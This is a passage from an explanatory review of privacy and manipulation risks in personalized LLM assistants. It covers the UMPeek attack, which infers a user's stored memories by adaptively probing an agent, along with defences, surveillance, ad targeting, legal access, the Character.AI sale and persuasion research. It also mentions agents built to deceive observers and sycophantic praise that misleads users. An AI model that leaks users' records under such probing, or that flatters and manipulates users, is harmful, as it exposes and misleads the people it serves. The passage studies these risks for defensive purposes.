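Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, turned this kind of reasoning into an attack called UMPeek. The attacker is an outsider the assistant is supposed to deal with, like the supplier, and has no access to the user's account and no background information about the user. The attacker may send only ordinary requests, so they can't ask the assistant what it remembers.

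UMPeek looks for choices that a request left open and lists explanations for them. It repeats the task to see whether the choice recurs, then switches to tasks for which the remaining explanations predict different choices. If the assistant orders a meat platter when the request left the food open, that counts against the explanation that the user is vegetarian, but choosing a steakhouse because the supplier asked for one does not. UMPeek accepts a claim based on a recommendation only if later behaviour supports it and nothing contradicts it. Li and colleagues also use a vegetarian example, and they exclude claims about the user's health, ethics or lifestyle.

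They tested the attack on four benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, everyday tasks, software tool use and questions about long conversations. They ran each with three memory systems (Mem0, Graphiti, and LangMem with LangGraph) and allowed up to 16 follow-up requests. UMPeek's average recovery score was 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method.

The recovery score compares the attacker's claims with a reference list of what the system knows about the user:

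score = 2 × matching claims / (claims on the list + claims the attacker made)

If the list has four claims and the attacker makes five, of which three match, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The score measures how closely the two sets of claims match, so 0.619 doesn't mean that the attack exposed 62% of users. A second score measured how well the recovered claims predicted the assistant's behaviour on three other tasks. UMPeek scored 0.289, and the best earlier method scored 0.147.

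The sixfold lead in recovery is partly because the earlier methods were designed for other purposes. Several try to extract stored text, which is inaccessible in this setting, and the two best infer traits from what people have written. Comparing versions of UMPeek is more informative. On a smaller set of cases, the full attack scored 0.651, while a version that sent a fixed series of requests scored 0.281, although both used about 15 follow-ups. The first answer alone scored 0.003. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from choosing each request based on earlier answers, much as PReF chooses its next comparison.

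UMPeek also makes many errors. In the same cases, only about 63% of its claims matched the reference list, even after it discarded those with too little support. The scoring compares wording, so some of the unmatched claims may have been correct but phrased differently. But an outsider who acted on every claim would often be wrong about the user.

### Tests on commercial services

Li and colleagues also attacked three commercial services that developers use to give AI agents a memory: Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Memory and the Mem0 Platform. They targeted 20 stored preferences on each service and allowed three requests per preference. UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best method, and found the preference in half of the cases. Its lead was less certain on Google's service, where the confidence intervals overlapped. In one case, UMPeek asked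 for lesser-known places in Iceland, received suggestions chosen for photographers, and inferred an interest in travel photography.

The researchers gave each service an invented user history, let it select what to store, and tested only preferences they had confirmed it stored. The 0.500 figure therefore measures how exposed a preference is once stored, and an outsider may be able to learn a far smaller share of everything a user says. OpenClaw, a personal assistant tested separately, stored only 28 of 206 facts about its invented users. For the 25 stored preferences the researchers then tested, however, its first answer revealed the preference.

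Invented users may also be easier targets than real ones, as in the tests of preference models. Li and colleagues describe only harmless preferences from these tests, for photography, aquariums and cycling. How well the attack would recover a political or religious preference is unknown.

### Traces of political opinions

There is some evidence that stored political opinions affect answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) filled ChatGPT's saved memory or its custom instructions, a field in which users describe themselves, with opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. The opinions covered guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and didn't name a party. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions, such as what the world's three biggest problems are. The answers for the Republican persona used the words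 "economy" and "local" more, and those for the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT with Republican custom instructions suggested securing borders and supporting church programmes.

It would still be hard to infer a user's party from one answer. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the overlap between two answers as the share of their distinct words that appear in both. The overlap between the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, averaged 23%. Between Republican and Democratic versions it was 24–25%, so answers for the same party were no more alike than answers for opposing ones. The researchers asked most questions only once per version, so chance accounts for some of the differences they describe. Answers without any stored opinions overlapped most with the Democratic ones, at 31–32%.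 If that holds more generally, a Republican record would be easier for an observer to detect than a Democratic one.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran a larger and better controlled test. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. For each question, the search results stayed the same and only a short memory about the user changed. A memory that the user identifies as a Republican moved the first three cited sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A memory that the user identifies as a Democrat had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect either.

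Hagar measured how memories change citations. The study didn't try to infer memories from citations, but its results show which memories would be easiest to detect. When GPT-6 Luna had a memory that the user likes a particular right-leaning publisher, it cited that publisher among its first three sources in 58% of answers, up from 8%. An observer who sees such a citation can therefore multiply the odds that the system has this memory by about seven. A memory of the user's party has a much weaker effect, so an observer would need many answers to detect it.

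The observer would also have to rule out other explanations for a rightward shift in citations. A memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election moved citations to the right by almost exactly as much as the Republican memory. But the memory about distrust also made the models cite misinformation or conspiracy articles in about six more answers per hundred, while the Republican memory had no detectable effect on such citations. This is the sort of difference UMPeek is designed to find, though this particular one would not help with OpenAI's models, which never cited those articles.

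### Reconstructing a reward function

If the assistant makes choices using a reward function specific to each user, an observer may be able to reconstruct that function from those choices. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best available. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether differential privacy prevents this reconstruction. They trained software agents to navigate 24 small grid worlds, using eight methods that add noise for privacy. The attacker knew the layout of each world and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing moves).

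The error in the reconstructed rewards did not depend on the privacy parameter ε, which ranged from 0.1 to 10, and was about the same when the agents trained without privacy protection. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making a policy private does not make the reward function private. They warn that a recommender with a separate policy for each user could leak that user's ratings in this way.

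A constant error doesn't prove that the attack succeeded, because an attack that failed equally at every setting would produce the same result. Some reconstructions clearly showed the obstacles and rewarding areas, while others marked dead ends as rewarding. The attacker also knew the whole policy, whereas Tom's supplier sees only a few lunches.

However, the guarantee is likely to fall short. It limits how much the policy can differ between two reward functions that are at most 1 apart, and the limit loosens as the distance grows. Suppose Tom's function gives vegetarian food +10 and meat −10, and another user's gives the reverse. These functions are about 28 apart, so even at ε = 0.5, the guarantee allows a result to be more than a million times as probable for Tom as for the other user. It does hide whether Tom's score for vegetarian food is 10 or 9.5, but the supplier isn't interested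 in that difference.

As with randomized response, making the choices more random gives less protection as choices accumulate. If Tom's assistant chose vegetarian food only 55% of the time, the expected number of vegetarian meals out of 400 would be two standard deviations above chance. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) analysed an older method that makes an agent's behaviour as random as possible while still earning a minimum reward. They prove that unless the agent ignores the rewards altogether, an observer with complete statistics on its behaviour can recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

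Chirra and colleagues propose misleading the observer instead. Their method makes the agent deliberately take some inferior routes so that these appear to be the rewarding ones, and limits how much reward it may give up. In their tests, it protected the reward function better than the earlier methods. Tom's assistant, for example, would sometimes book a steakhouse to deceive his supplier.

### Filtering answers and withholding choices

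Li and colleagues tested three defences against UMPeek. PrivacyChecker checks whether each answer is appropriate to disclose, and the Theory-of-Mind defence assesses how the person asking could use it. The third defence, counterfactual control, compares the assistant's choice with the one it would have made without the user's record. Counterfactual control adds up the differences over successive requests and withholds personalized choices once the total passes a threshold.

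The table gives the average recovery score, where lower is better for the user, and a measure of usefulness on each benchmark, where higher is better. The benchmarks measure usefulness differently, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Recovery score | Usefulness, PersonaMem-v2 | Usefulness, PersonaLens | Usefulness, ETAPP | Usefulness, LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
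| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory-of-Mind defence | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much under PrivacyChecker as without a defence, and about 90% as much under the Theory-of-Mind defence. Both defences check one answer at a time, but the attack combines many answers that each look harmless, such as the name of a vegetarian restaurant.

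Counterfactual control lowered recovery the most, but it was less useful than the Theory-of-Mind defence on all four benchmarks. When the researchers loosened its threshold, usefulness rose on all four and recovery rose on three. Tom's case illustrates this tradeoff. Without his record, the assistant might have suggested a steakhouse. Tom wants the assistant to suggest the vegetarian restaurant instead, but the supplier can use that change as evidence about him.

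Withholding a choice can be revealing too. If the assistant answers all the supplier's questions except those about food, the supplier may suspect that it has information about Tom's diet. UMPeek doesn't treat omissions as evidence, so these results may overstate the protection against an attacker who does.

### What secrecy costs, and from whom

No defence can entirely prevent a useful personalized choice from revealing something about the user to anyone who sees it. Differential privacy limits the accuracy of a choice just as it limits the accuracy of a user vector. With ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, an assistant that is equally accurate for vegetarians and meat-eaters will choose the wrong lunch at least a third of the time, however long the user has had it.

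*Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proves a general version of this result for systems that repeatedly receive information about a user, choose an option and learn from the response. If the choice itself has to satisfy differential privacy with an ε below ln 2, the total loss from poor choices grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the average loss per choice never falls to zero, even with more experience.

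The result changes if only the user sees the choice. Shariff and Sheffet use a weaker requirement, joint differential privacy, which lets the choice made for Tom depend fully on his data but allows later choices for other people to depend on it only very slightly. The total loss then grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so the average loss per choice after 10,000 choices is about a tenth of what it was after 100. *Beyond Covariance Matrix* (2025) finds that this kind of privacy barely increases the loss in the linear models it considers. Tom could therefore get vegetarian suggestions on his own screen while other users of the system learned almost nothing about him.

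Joint differential privacy doesn't protect Tom from his supplier, who sees the choice made for him. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) rejects joint differential privacy for this reason, in a setting where a third party, such as the platform, observes the recommendations. The problem grows when assistants act for people as well as advise them, because shops, caterers and airlines then see what the assistant chooses.

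Even then, much of the leakage is unnecessary. A caterer has to know that the food should be vegetarian, but a shop selling Tom a printer doesn't. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) includes a test for such cases, in which two customers need the same product and differ only in private circumstances irrelevant to the purchase. A judge reads the shop's log of everything the assistant did and guesses which customer it was working for. A separate test measures whether the log reveals any of those circumstances. An assistant could avoid mentioning a customer's illness and still reveal it through the products it looked at.

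*AgentTell* (2026) studies the same problem in agents that use a web browser. The user tells the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent reads the user's job title and department in a staff directory, then looks for relevant material on another site. If it opens a page meant for one department, it reveals the user's department without stating it. The test also includes general pages that the agent could use to complete the task without revealing the department.

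Bargaining is another case where the other side doesn't need the information. Tom's caterer has to know the menu but not the most Tom would pay. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations in which an agent raised its offers towards a secret budget. From the offers and their timing, the best attack estimated the budget to within 5% of the scale in about 83% of cases. Adding random noise to the offers, mostly the early ones, lowered the accuracy of the attacks to 33–40%, but it also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90% and made reaching agreement take about 1.4 times as long. Real negotiations may leak less, because the simulated agents followed a formula that led straight to the budget. However, the simulated attacker only watched, and one who made strategic offers might learn more.

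The buyer gains nothing from the seller's knowing the budget, so noise can hide it at a moderate cost. Tom's diet is harder to hide from the caterer, because the order has to reveal it, but he can limit how often outsiders question the assistant. If the assistant sent its suggestions to him and he forwarded one, the supplier would still see a vegetarian restaurant, but she couldn't then send the assistant 16 requests of her own. The company that runs the assistant would see every choice in either case.

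## Surveillance: who can read or query the record

The company that runs Tom's assistant can open his file, whereas his supplier had to guess from a few lunches what it contained. The company can also open every other user's file, sort users by what the files contain and decide how to treat each group. *Surveillance* here means this kind of systematic observation or assessment of people by a holder of their records.

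A leak gives information to someone who has no right to it, as when a bug shows one user another user's chats. It can harm people even if nobody assesses them. Surveillance involves assessing people, and it can go on for years without any record leaving the company. A thief who steals the files and then uses them to sort people is responsible for both.

### Polling people who never answered

The argument that preference models make surveillance easier has four premises. A preference model predicts a person's answers to questions nobody has asked them. Whoever holds the models can query them about many people without those people's knowledge. The holder can act on the predictions even if they are often wrong. And using a model may be easier than questioning the person. If all four are true, the holder could assess the opinions of named individuals who never agreed to share them.

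A holder of PReF vectors for a million users could estimate who favours stricter immigration rules without sending the users a message or causing any change they would notice in their answers. The holder would write 50 pairs of statements, each with one statement in favour and one against, matched for length and tone. It would run the 100 statements through φ and average the feature differences within the pairs into a single list d. Each user's score would then be λ · d, where λ is that user's vector. Running φ takes most of the computation, but it needs only 100 runs however many users there are. With eight numbers per vector, scoring all the users takes eight million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

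Whether the scores mean anything depends on what the training covered. Suppose the first two functions in φ measure detail and informality, as before, and a third separates answers for and against stricter rules. With d = (0, 0, 1.5), a user whose vector is (1.2, −0.8, 1.0) gets a score of 1.5, which means a 0.82 probability of choosing the statement in favour. A system trained only on help with spreadsheets would have no third function, so if the statements matched perfectly in style, it would give every user a probability of 0.5, and the holder could see that the attempt had failed.

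A small mismatch in style makes the failure harder to see. If the statements in favour are half a unit less informal, the spreadsheet system gives this user a probability of 0.60 and a user with the vector (0.3, 0.9) a probability of 0.39. The holder may believe the system has sorted a million people by their views on immigration, when it has sorted them by their taste for formal prose. To check, the holder would need some users whose views it already knows.

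Predictions about a user also depend on the choices that user has made. If someone has never chosen between answers that differ on immigration, PReF gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The method of Cai and colleagues starts from typical weights, so it could assign that person the typical user's opinion. In either system, a list of a million names might contain real information about only a small fraction of them.

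### How well the premises hold

The premise about unasked questions is true of any preference model in a weak sense, because the model gives a number for any pair of answers, but that number may not be informative. Sorensen and colleagues' written profiles supported predictions about new moral questions. On real people's ratings in PRISM, however, personalized methods barely improved on a shared model. The premise is therefore much better supported for a record that states a person's opinions in words than for a vector learned from ordinary clicks.

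Companies already query their records about many people at once. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a model that predicts which accounts belong to people under 18, so that the company can avoid showing them ads. Its inputs include a user's stated age, usual times of use and general topics of conversation. The purpose is protective and the company discloses the practice, but it still assesses users without asking them. Users who read the help page learn that the model makes these predictions, but not what it predicted about them.

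Whether a holder can act on poor predictions depends on who is harmed by the mistakes. When a trait is rare, most of the people a classifier flags may not have it. An advertiser loses almost nothing by showing a few thousand people the wrong ad, and an employer who uses a score to decide whom to interview will seldom hear from the people it passed over. A prosecutor has to prove the claim in court and can't rely on a score in the same way. The claim that holders can act on poor predictions is strongest for screening, where the person affected may never learn that a prediction was used.

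A pollster who wants to know what share of the public supports a policy will get more accurate answers by asking a sample of people than by using chatbot records. The records become attractive to someone who wants the views of particular people, especially people who would refuse to answer, lie, or ask why the question had come up. Only the company that has the records can use them easily, because anyone else must first get access.

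### What ChatGPT had saved

The most detailed evidence of what a commercial system keeps comes from ChatGPT's saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from data supplied by 80 users, who had used their right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to get copies of their own records. Only 65 of them had any entries. The 80 users each had at least 100 conversations, were mostly men, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, so the figures may not describe ChatGPT's users in general.

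ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without the user asking. To measure this, the researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found such a phrase before 84 entries. A keyword search can miss requests in unusual wording or another language, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in languages other than English. A larger audit suggests that missed requests had little effect on the figure. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in four languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found that 95% of the entries followed no request.

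Using GPT-4o to label the entries, Dash and colleagues estimated that 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. More than half of the participants had at least one entry of the protected kind, although OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless asked. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough estimate. It is also probably too low, because the GDPR's definition covers any information about an identifiable person, and every entry belongs to somebody's account.

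The audit also found psychological insights in 52% of the entries, though the term covers much more than descriptions of someone's character. The researchers used seven categories of mental state, and 73% of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Beliefs, the category that includes a person's values, appeared in 11% of the psychological entries, or about 6% of all entries. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. The labels are more reliable here, with 93% agreement between the researchers and the model.

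The figure of 84% for memories grounded in what users had said measures overlap in wording. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history. That history included earlier memories written by ChatGPT, so a mistaken entry could help make a later one look well grounded. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. When GPT-4o compared meaning instead, it rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn a request for arguments against abortion into a record that the user opposes abortion.

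Both audits describe a system that OpenAI has since replaced as the default. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced the new design in June 2026. A background process now learns from many conversations, revises what it has stored over time, and shows the user a summary they can correct. Zaman and Hoque note that by September users could no longer see individual entries unless they switched back to the old setting, and that the data export no longer seemed to include any. The new system may store more or less than the old one, but outside researchers can't count its entries as both audits did.

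### Advertising

Advertising is the clearest case of a company using these records for a purpose other than improving answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and by August had added countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. Users can turn off the use of past chats and memory. Practice seems to vary, as Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which ads draw only on the current topic, general location and device until the user opts in. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

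Meta announced a similar step in October 2025. Starting that December, in most countries, it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to select ads and posts. It said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to target ads.

OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. If so, advertising doesn't reveal the record to advertisers, but the company holding it still assesses each user for a commercial purpose. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics and does not accept political ads. These rules limit where ads appear and who may buy them, but they would not by themselves stop a memory about an illness from affecting which ad appears beside a chat about mattresses.

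An advertiser might also learn about a user from a click. If a shop could show an ad only to people planning a wedding, it could guess that anyone who clicked the ad was planning one. How much a click reveals depends on how narrowly OpenAI lets advertisers target their ads, and the company says it has guardrails against narrow targeting.

### Courts, police, employers and intruders

Courts have already ordered access to large collections of chats. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing copyright cases brought by news publishers and authors, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs were looking for evidence of copying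 rather than for users' beliefs, but the case still kept deleted chats on file for users who were not parties to it.

The police have also searched in the other direction, from a text to a person. In October 2025 Forbes reported on what appeared to be the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal investigators were looking for the operator of a child-abuse site and knew of two prompts the suspect had mentioned to an undercover agent. They asked OpenAI to identify the person who had typed them and to supply their other conversations. The investigators were searching for one suspect in a serious crime, not surveilling a population, but the case shows that a company's logs can connect a sentence to a name. A government with fewer legal restraints could ask for everyone who had typed a certain kind of sentence.

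OpenAI gives administrators of its Enterprise plan a tool for exporting employees' conversations, and companies use it for legal and security checks. If an employee uses a work account to ask about union rights or a medical condition, the question becomes part of a record that the employer can search.

Intruders can read records without anyone's permission. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, some containing chat history. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. The leak would have led to surveillance only if someone had copied the logs and used them to assess the people in them.

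### The sale of Character.AI

When a company is sold, the buyer may get all its records at once. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) lists chat logs, IP addresses, locations and risk scores among the data for sale. The data covered an estimated 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The chats were often intimate, since many people had used the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. The risk scores are assessments of users, so the company was offering some conclusions about people as well as what they had written.

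The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on the users' privacy, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it. In mid-November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge made the company name it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) notes that the $10 million opening offer placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

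The attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and the 41 states named in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* objected. They argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company maintained that its privacy policy allowed the transfer.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says user data will move with the platform so people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that no accounts or data of under-18s will move. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing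 is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

This may be the best available result for an adult who wants to keep using the service, since the alternative could be losing years of conversations. But those conversations will now be held by a company the user didn't choose to confide in. The exclusion of minors also works only for accounts that the company knows belong to minors, so a 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date could be included with the adults. If the company trained its models on minors' chats, transferring the models also transfers whatever they learned from those chats.

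Other bankruptcies have put personal records on the market. In 2025 a judge approved the sale of the genetics company 23andMe, which held genetic data on millions of people. *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (Ruwitch, 2025) describes how the drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million bid, and how the sale to a nonprofit run by a co-founder then avoided a transfer to an outside company. In August 2026 Google won an auction for de-identified data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines (PPC Land, *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million*). The data was auctioned separately, without a service that customers could go on using.

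### What would be different about vectors

All of these cases concern chats, memories or other conventional records. No public case shows a court, an employer, a thief or a buyer obtaining learned user vectors and using them to infer people's opinions. OpenAI's descriptions of its ads mention chats and memories but not vectors.

The routes would also work less well for vectors, which are of little use without φ. An employer, or an investigator with a warrant, would need the company to run φ or hand it over. A thief who took only the vectors would need to already know some users' religion or party to interpret them. Selling the whole company removes this obstacle, because the buyer gets both the vectors and φ. Character.AI's buyer is due to receive the company's AI models along with its user data, and if the company had kept user vectors, the deal could have included them too.

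### Raw chats reveal more than any summary

One objection to worrying about preference models is that the company already has users' conversations, which reveal more about them. A chat can contain a diagnosis, a confession or a political argument in the user's own words, none of which appears in a vector made from clicks. Zaman and Hoque's figures support this objection, since they rated 6,532 conversations but only 256 memory entries as posing a high or extreme risk to health privacy.

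The usual reply is that a compact record is easier to search, compare, keep and transfer. It is easier to search, but that advantage is shrinking. The participants in Zaman and Hoque's study had written about 1,000 prompts each on average. If a prompt has 40 words and a language model can read a million words for 10 cents, reading the prompts of a million such users would cost about $4,000. Reading a 500-word memory file for each of them would cost about $50, and scoring their vectors would cost almost nothing. These savings might matter to a small company but would be negligible for a government.

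A memory file contains more sensitive material for its length than the chats do. About 3.6% of items were high-risk in both, but a conversation averaged six prompts plus the replies, while a memory is usually a sentence or two. Zaman and Hoque also argue that condensing chats into memories makes people easier to identify, but the equal percentages don't show this. They report that 41% of memories contained health information, although they scored 82% of the entries as having no personal health data.

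Preference vectors make users easier to compare than raw chats do. Vectors fitted with the same φ put every user on the same scale, so whoever holds them can rank a million people with one calculation. Chats have no common scale until someone creates one, for instance by having a language model rate each user's conversations from 0 to 10. Those ratings are themselves a compact record, so systematic surveillance of raw chats tends to produce the kind of summary that a personalized system has from the start.

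Keeping or transferring the record matters most after the chats have been deleted. A vector of eight numbers takes up 32 bytes in a common format, so the vectors of a million users fit in a 32-megabyte file. A company could truthfully say it had deleted its old conversations and still keep a record that predicts its users' choices. A later owner, court or thief might then have only the preference model to use. If the company still stores the chats, the model mainly saves time.

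### What people feel free to ask

People who know that a company keeps and studies their questions may stop asking some of them. The evidence for this in chatbots is thin. In Zaman and Hoque's data, 21% of conversations contained personal health information, so these users had evidently not stopped asking about their health. That figure may be too high, because the classifier counted any symptom as the user's own unless the user made clear otherwise. The data also do not include questions that people decided not to type. Many of the users may also have been unaware of what ChatGPT was saving, since it did not always show a notice of a new memory in the researchers' own tests.

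OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had not affected measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures. A person who trusts a product in general can still avoid asking it about an abortion.

Older research on government surveillance did find an effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's monitoring. Those readers were reacting to months of news coverage about a government that could prosecute them, whereas a user vector can't discourage people from asking questions if they don't know it exists. OpenAI has introduced ads at different times in different countries. Someone with access to its logs could therefore check whether questions about health, sex and politics became rarer in each country after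 users learned that past chats could influence the ads.

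## Manipulation: using the record to change what a person thinks or does

Besides learning about its users from their records, a company could use the records to change what those users think or do, by choosing which argument, advert or compliment each person sees. *Manipulation* here means influencing what someone thinks or does by a method that bypasses their judgement, such as deceiving them or exploiting a fear or a craving. Persuasion means giving a person reasons and leaving them free to weigh those reasons. Tailoring, which means fitting a message to its recipient, can be used for either.

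*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. A chatbot can therefore be sycophantic without flattering the user, for example by describing a strike as the user's political side would.

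This definition of manipulation doesn't require intent. If a chatbot talks a lonely user into dropping their friends, the user is just as badly off whether someone planned it or training produced it by accident. Intent does matter for blame, and some people would reserve the word for deliberate cases.

### Three cases

An assistant can use a person's profile to frame an argument in that person's own values. For example, when a user whose profile scores high on security and low on care for others asks about wind farms, the assistant stresses independence from foreign gas and says little about the effects of climate change on poor countries. If its claims are true, this is persuasion. The user gets a reason that matters to them, and the reason would be just as good if they knew how the assistant had picked it. It becomes manipulation if the assistant also uses the profile to decide what to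 hide. Suppose the wind farm would make local power cuts more likely, and the assistant leaves this out because someone who values security would mind.

An advert timed to a known weakness is manipulation even if everything in it is true. Suppose someone has told a chatbot that they gamble when they can't sleep, and an advert for a betting site appears at two in the morning. The timing gives them no reason to bet, but it works because they are least able to resist at that hour. A label explaining why the advert appeared might not help. An advert for a mattress would use the same information to offer something they may still be glad of the next day. A system that matches adverts to past chats, as ChatGPT's can, could have the information needed to show either advert.

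An assistant that never contradicts its user is harder to classify. A runner who asks for encouragement before a marathon and gets it has not been manipulated. But if the same person asks whether a business plan is sound, and the assistant praises it because this user likes praise, they will wrongly believe that the assistant has assessed the plan. The case meets the definition of manipulation if they then invest their savings, because the deception has changed what they did, but it is only sycophancy if they ignore the praise.

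### From what a person likes to what changes their mind

The simplest way to use a preference model for influence is to generate several messages, score each with the user's reward function and send the one with the highest score. Shenfeld and colleagues picked their personalized answers this way. Suppose a campaign has three messages in favour of the same ballot measure. The features, as before, are detail and informality:

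| Message | Features | Score for λ = (1.2, −0.8) | Score for λ = (0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| B | (0.5, −1) | 1.4 | −0.75 |
| C | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0.9 |

The first user gets message B and the second gets C. However, the scores only predict which message each user would pick as the better answer. A user may like a well-written argument for the measure and still vote against it. A message telling opponents they are right might score higher than all three.

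To change minds, the campaign also needs to know how liking relates to persuasion. If both vary among the candidate messages along bell curves, picking the best-liked message changes the average persuasive effect by about

gain = ρ · m · s

where ρ is the correlation between liking and persuasive effect, s is the standard deviation of the persuasive effects, and m depends on the number of candidates (about 1.63 for twelve). Suppose s is 2 points on a 100-point opinion scale. With ρ = 0.2, choosing the best-liked of twelve messages gains 0.65 points. With ρ = 0 it gains nothing, and if people dislike the messages that move them, it makes the campaign less persuasive. A campaign that could predict the persuasive effect itself would gain about 3.3 points.

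Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a predictor of that kind. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions recorded before and after, to predict changes in belief instead of liking. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, but added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained heavily. The researchers suggest that those models' replies vary less, which would mean a smaller s in the formula.

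A log of clicks on chatbot answers doesn't record people's opinions before and after they read the answers, so its holder can't train a predictor of opinion change without collecting more data. The equivalent data for purchases is easier to get, because an advertising system records which adverts people acted on.

There is some direct evidence that the replies people like most are not always the ones that persuade them most. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot answered ordinary messages while slipping in political arguments. For 437 of these messages, the researchers generated a second reply with an instruction to persuade openly. A general reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher, although open persuasion was far more effective in the experiment. The comparison is a little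 unfair, since someone who asks for a recipe will dislike any reply that starts a debate, and it doesn't show how liking and persuasion are related when a person wants to discuss politics.

Predicting what will get a person to act may require a separate model from predicting what will change their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with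 so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. In the second study, the instruction to argue with facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign.

### How much personal data adds to an argument

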